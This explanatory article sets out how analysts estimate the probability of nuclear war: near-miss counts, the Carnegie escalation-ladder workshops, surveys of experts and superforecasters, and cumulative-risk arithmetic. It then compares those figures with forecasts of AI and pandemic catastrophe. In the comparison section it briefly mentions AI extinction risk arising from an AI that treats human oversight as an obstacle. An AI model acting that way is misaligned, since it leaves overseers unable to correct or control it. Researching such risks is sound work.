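Casualty and famine estimates assume that a war happens, so comparing nuclear war with other dangers also requires an estimate of how likely it is. The usual method multiplies the chance of an event by the deaths it would cause. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a war that kills 5 billion people, roughly the worst famine estimate, comes to 5 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-10 chance of a war that kills 20 million comes to 2 million.

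Leaders act on such judgements even when they are rough. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. This assessment apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow, according to *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute.

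### A record too short for a frequency

The chance of nuclear war is hard to estimate from past cases because there are almost none. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in thousands of similar houses, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, three days apart in 1945, against a country that had none and did not know they existed.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on predicting threats to humanity. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that participants disagreed about which past frequency of nuclear catastrophe to start from. Some counted one event in 77 years, or 1.3 percent a year, and some counted two, or 2.6 percent. Others counted none, because the 1945 bombings killed far fewer people than the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required.

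The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence about how likely one is. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding it for 81 years. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding it would have been 92 percent. Some forecasters used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 81 years that gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent, so the record fits almost any estimate that people seriously propose.

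### Counting near misses

One way to estimate the probability of nuclear war without relying on a historical frequency is to use the times it came close. An analyst lists these incidents, estimates the chance that each could have ended in war, and adds up the chances. The best-known incidents are the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false.

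John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Averaged over 81 years, that crisis adds 0.4 to 0.6 percent to the annual risk. Ten other incidents would add 0.12 percent a year if each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, or 1.2 percent if each had a 10 percent chance.

This method is weak because nobody can check the chance assigned to an incident that ended peacefully. Forecasters in the tournament who gave near misses more weight also gave higher estimates of the risk. They pointed out that governments may have kept some incidents secret, and one team called any adjustment for near misses "very subjective". A false alarm that an officer caught can be evidence of luck or of a working safeguard. The Kherson assessment also can't be tested, because it applied only if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops, and Russia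 withdrew them first.

### Multiplying the steps to war

Other analysts break the path to war into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the results. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (Pearce, Khaksari and Denkenberger, 2019), a paper about eating tree leaves after a catastrophe, cites two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year.

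The Carnegie study shows how much such a result depends on who supplies the numbers. In 2024 it brought 36 experts and skilled forecasters to three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. The participants considered four imaginary crises for each country, each starting with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of moving up a ladder of six thresholds:

1. The initial crisis
2. Another 100 deaths
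3. A nuclear alert by the adversary
4. Nuclear use by the adversary in the region
5. Nuclear use by the United States
6. Nuclear use by the adversary against a US state

If each of the five steps up the ladder has a 10 percent chance, the chance of reaching the top is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step thus produces a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Participants could also allow for a crisis that skipped steps, which widened the range further. For one crisis with China, the chance of reaching the top was about 9 percent by one participant's numbers and less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> by another's.

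The participants' field of expertise did not affect how likely they thought escalation was. In discussion, most of them stressed how unpredictable a crisis would be, but by their estimates, 70 to 75 percent of the risk of reaching the highest level of escalation came from a single route, though they disagreed about which one. In about two thirds of their forecasts, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach a US state.

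These figures also apply only once a deadly crisis has begun. To turn them into a yearly risk, an analyst would have to estimate how often such crises occur.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can also estimate the risk without a model, by surveying people for their overall judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. It covered 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. Half of the participants spent nine hours or more on the survey.

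The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts, 1 percent among the superforecasters and 10 percent in a separate sample of the US public. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that conflict and four others: the United States and China, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

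Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an announcement of a seminar on the survey, gives the same medians, so they predate the end of New START in February 2026.

The 2022 tournament used a much higher threshold. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks estimated the chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate and persuasive forecasts. The median estimate was 8 percent among the nuclear specialists, who numbered only 13, and 4 percent among the superforecasters.

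The table sets these results beside two older surveys. The last column gives the constant yearly chance that would produce each median.

| Year | Event | Who answered | Median | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | More than 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.11% |
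| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after the 2005 survey, but that does not refute a forecast of 20 percent. The superforecasters gave about the same yearly chance to a war that kills 10 million people as to one that kills some 800 million. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless nearly every war of the smaller size would grow into the larger one, or the danger fell between 2022 and 2024. Another possible explanation is that people cannot estimate such small probabilities precisely.

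When researchers asked members of the public for the odds of human extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower, according to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but the tournament did not test this.

The superforecasters' record is also a limited guide, because most of the evidence for their skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead. Few of the experts in the 2024 survey came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts they assessed would take place.

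### From a yearly chance to a lifetime chance

A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance is p each year and never changes, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 1 percent a year over 50 years:

1. The chance of no war in a single year is 0.99.
2. The chance of no war in 50 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is 0.605.
3. The chance of at least one war is therefore 39.5 percent, or about 40 percent.

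If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance over a century is 63 percent. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the way this risk builds up to flying: someone with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight will probably have one within 100 flights. At the yearly rate implied by the experts in the 2024 survey, the chance over 50 years is about 11 percent, and at the superforecasters' rate it is about 2.5 percent.

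The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous and that no year affects the next, but neither assumption is likely to be true. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s, and a crisis can last for years or teach governments to be more careful. The tournament's teams disagreed over whether to spread the risk evenly or to treat the period after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as unusually dangerous.

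Uncertainty about the annual rate can also lower the 50-year probability. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance of war within 50 years is 32 percent instead of 40. Each further year without nuclear war makes the lower rate more likely. The 40 percent figure therefore illustrates how risk accumulates but is a poor forecast.

### What would raise or lower the risk

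Participants in the 2024 survey also estimated how particular events would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert expected a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to roughly double the risk and an Iranian nuclear weapon to raise it by half. The experts gave each of those two events a 25 percent chance of happening by 2030. Summits between rivals, a North Korean nuclear test and even the accidental explosion of a warhead did not change the median estimate.

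Participants preferred two of six policies. One was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25 percent. The other was for each of those states to review its own safeguards against accidental or mistaken use, which would cut it by 20 percent. All six policies together would halve the risk. But the experts gave each of the two preferred policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption, so the network's expected effect is to cut the risk by about 4 percent.

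The Carnegie Endowment study recommends more work on preventing early nuclear alerts. Its participants' estimates implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that an adversary that put its forces on alert would do so before 100 people had died. Alerts have happened before, so analysts understand them better than anything that might follow a nuclear explosion.

Artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems could also change the risk. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many of the systems that governments use to monitor and direct their nuclear forces. They assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, rather than authorising launches, targeting or giving advice in a crisis. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution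 specifically about the risks of integrating AI into these systems. The six policies in the 2024 survey included an agreement among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France on a joint method for assessing those risks and a moratorium on high-risk uses.

### Nuclear war beside AI and engineered pandemics

The tournament asked about several threats in the same terms, so its results are directly comparable. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the results with the estimates the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* in 2020. Ord's figures run to 2120 and cover any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which is broader than extinction.

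| Threat | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: specialists | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: specialists | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – | 3.3% |

In each row, the specialists are experts on that threat. The pathogen figures come from a survey done after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing the subject in teams might spread dangerous ideas.

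Whether nuclear weapons or AI ranks as the greater risk depends on the measure. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction, which was about 2 percent of the time for nuclear weapons and 18 percent for AI. The specialists' figures give 7 and 25 percent. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving nuclear weapons the largest share, but they put AI first when asked where additional money should go.

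The tournament defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths, so its probabilities don't show how many people would die beyond that. In Xia and colleagues' largest war scenario, the explosions and fires kill 360 million people, so even that war would count as a catastrophe only if famine followed. A forecast of 4 or 8 percent therefore reflects a judgement about soot as well as war. Some tournament forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one.

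Extinction is much less likely. Even the famine estimate of more than 5 billion deaths leaves around a billion people alive. Forecasters also noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in remote places such as Pacific islands. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, find that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to deal with other threats. The nuclear specialists' estimate of 0.55 percent therefore looks high, and it comes from only 13 people.

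In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement, quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, calling for the prevention of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probabilities and mentions extinction only in connection with AI. It gives the three threats similar importance, but they could still differ in likelihood and in kind.

### Why nuclear war is a usable baseline, and where it fails

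Nuclear war is the best documented of these threats. Analysts have counted the weapons in the largest arsenals to within a few percent, governments have measured the effects of hundreds of atmospheric tests, and doctors have followed the survivors of two wartime attacks for decades. Forecasters therefore know what a warhead does to a city, but they still have to judge whether leaders would use the weapons, where they would aim them and how much soot would rise into the atmosphere.

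Estimates of extinction from AI rest mainly on arguments about systems that did not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins link extinction most directly to a loss of control over an AI that can plan better than people and treats human oversight as an obstacle. No past event shows how often that would happen or how many people it would kill. In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something equally bad, while other researchers consider it very unlikely.

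Ord says his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, and note that critics consider Ord's figure for engineered pandemics too high. That figure is 330 times the superforecasters' estimate, although part of the gap comes from his broader definition and later date.

The AI forecasts have also become outdated faster than the nuclear ones. Usable nuclear warheads have increased by only about 5 percent since 2017, but AI has advanced much faster than the tournament's participants expected. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI specialists put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters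 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a 2025 review of the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

Faster progress in AI is a reason to doubt the low estimates of AI risk, but it does not show that the high ones are right. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters did not favour any particular view of the long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument barely changed either side's views.

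The threats also overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list contributing to military escalation among the ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. A nuclear war that began that way could count under both AI and nuclear war, so adding up the table's rows would overstate the total.
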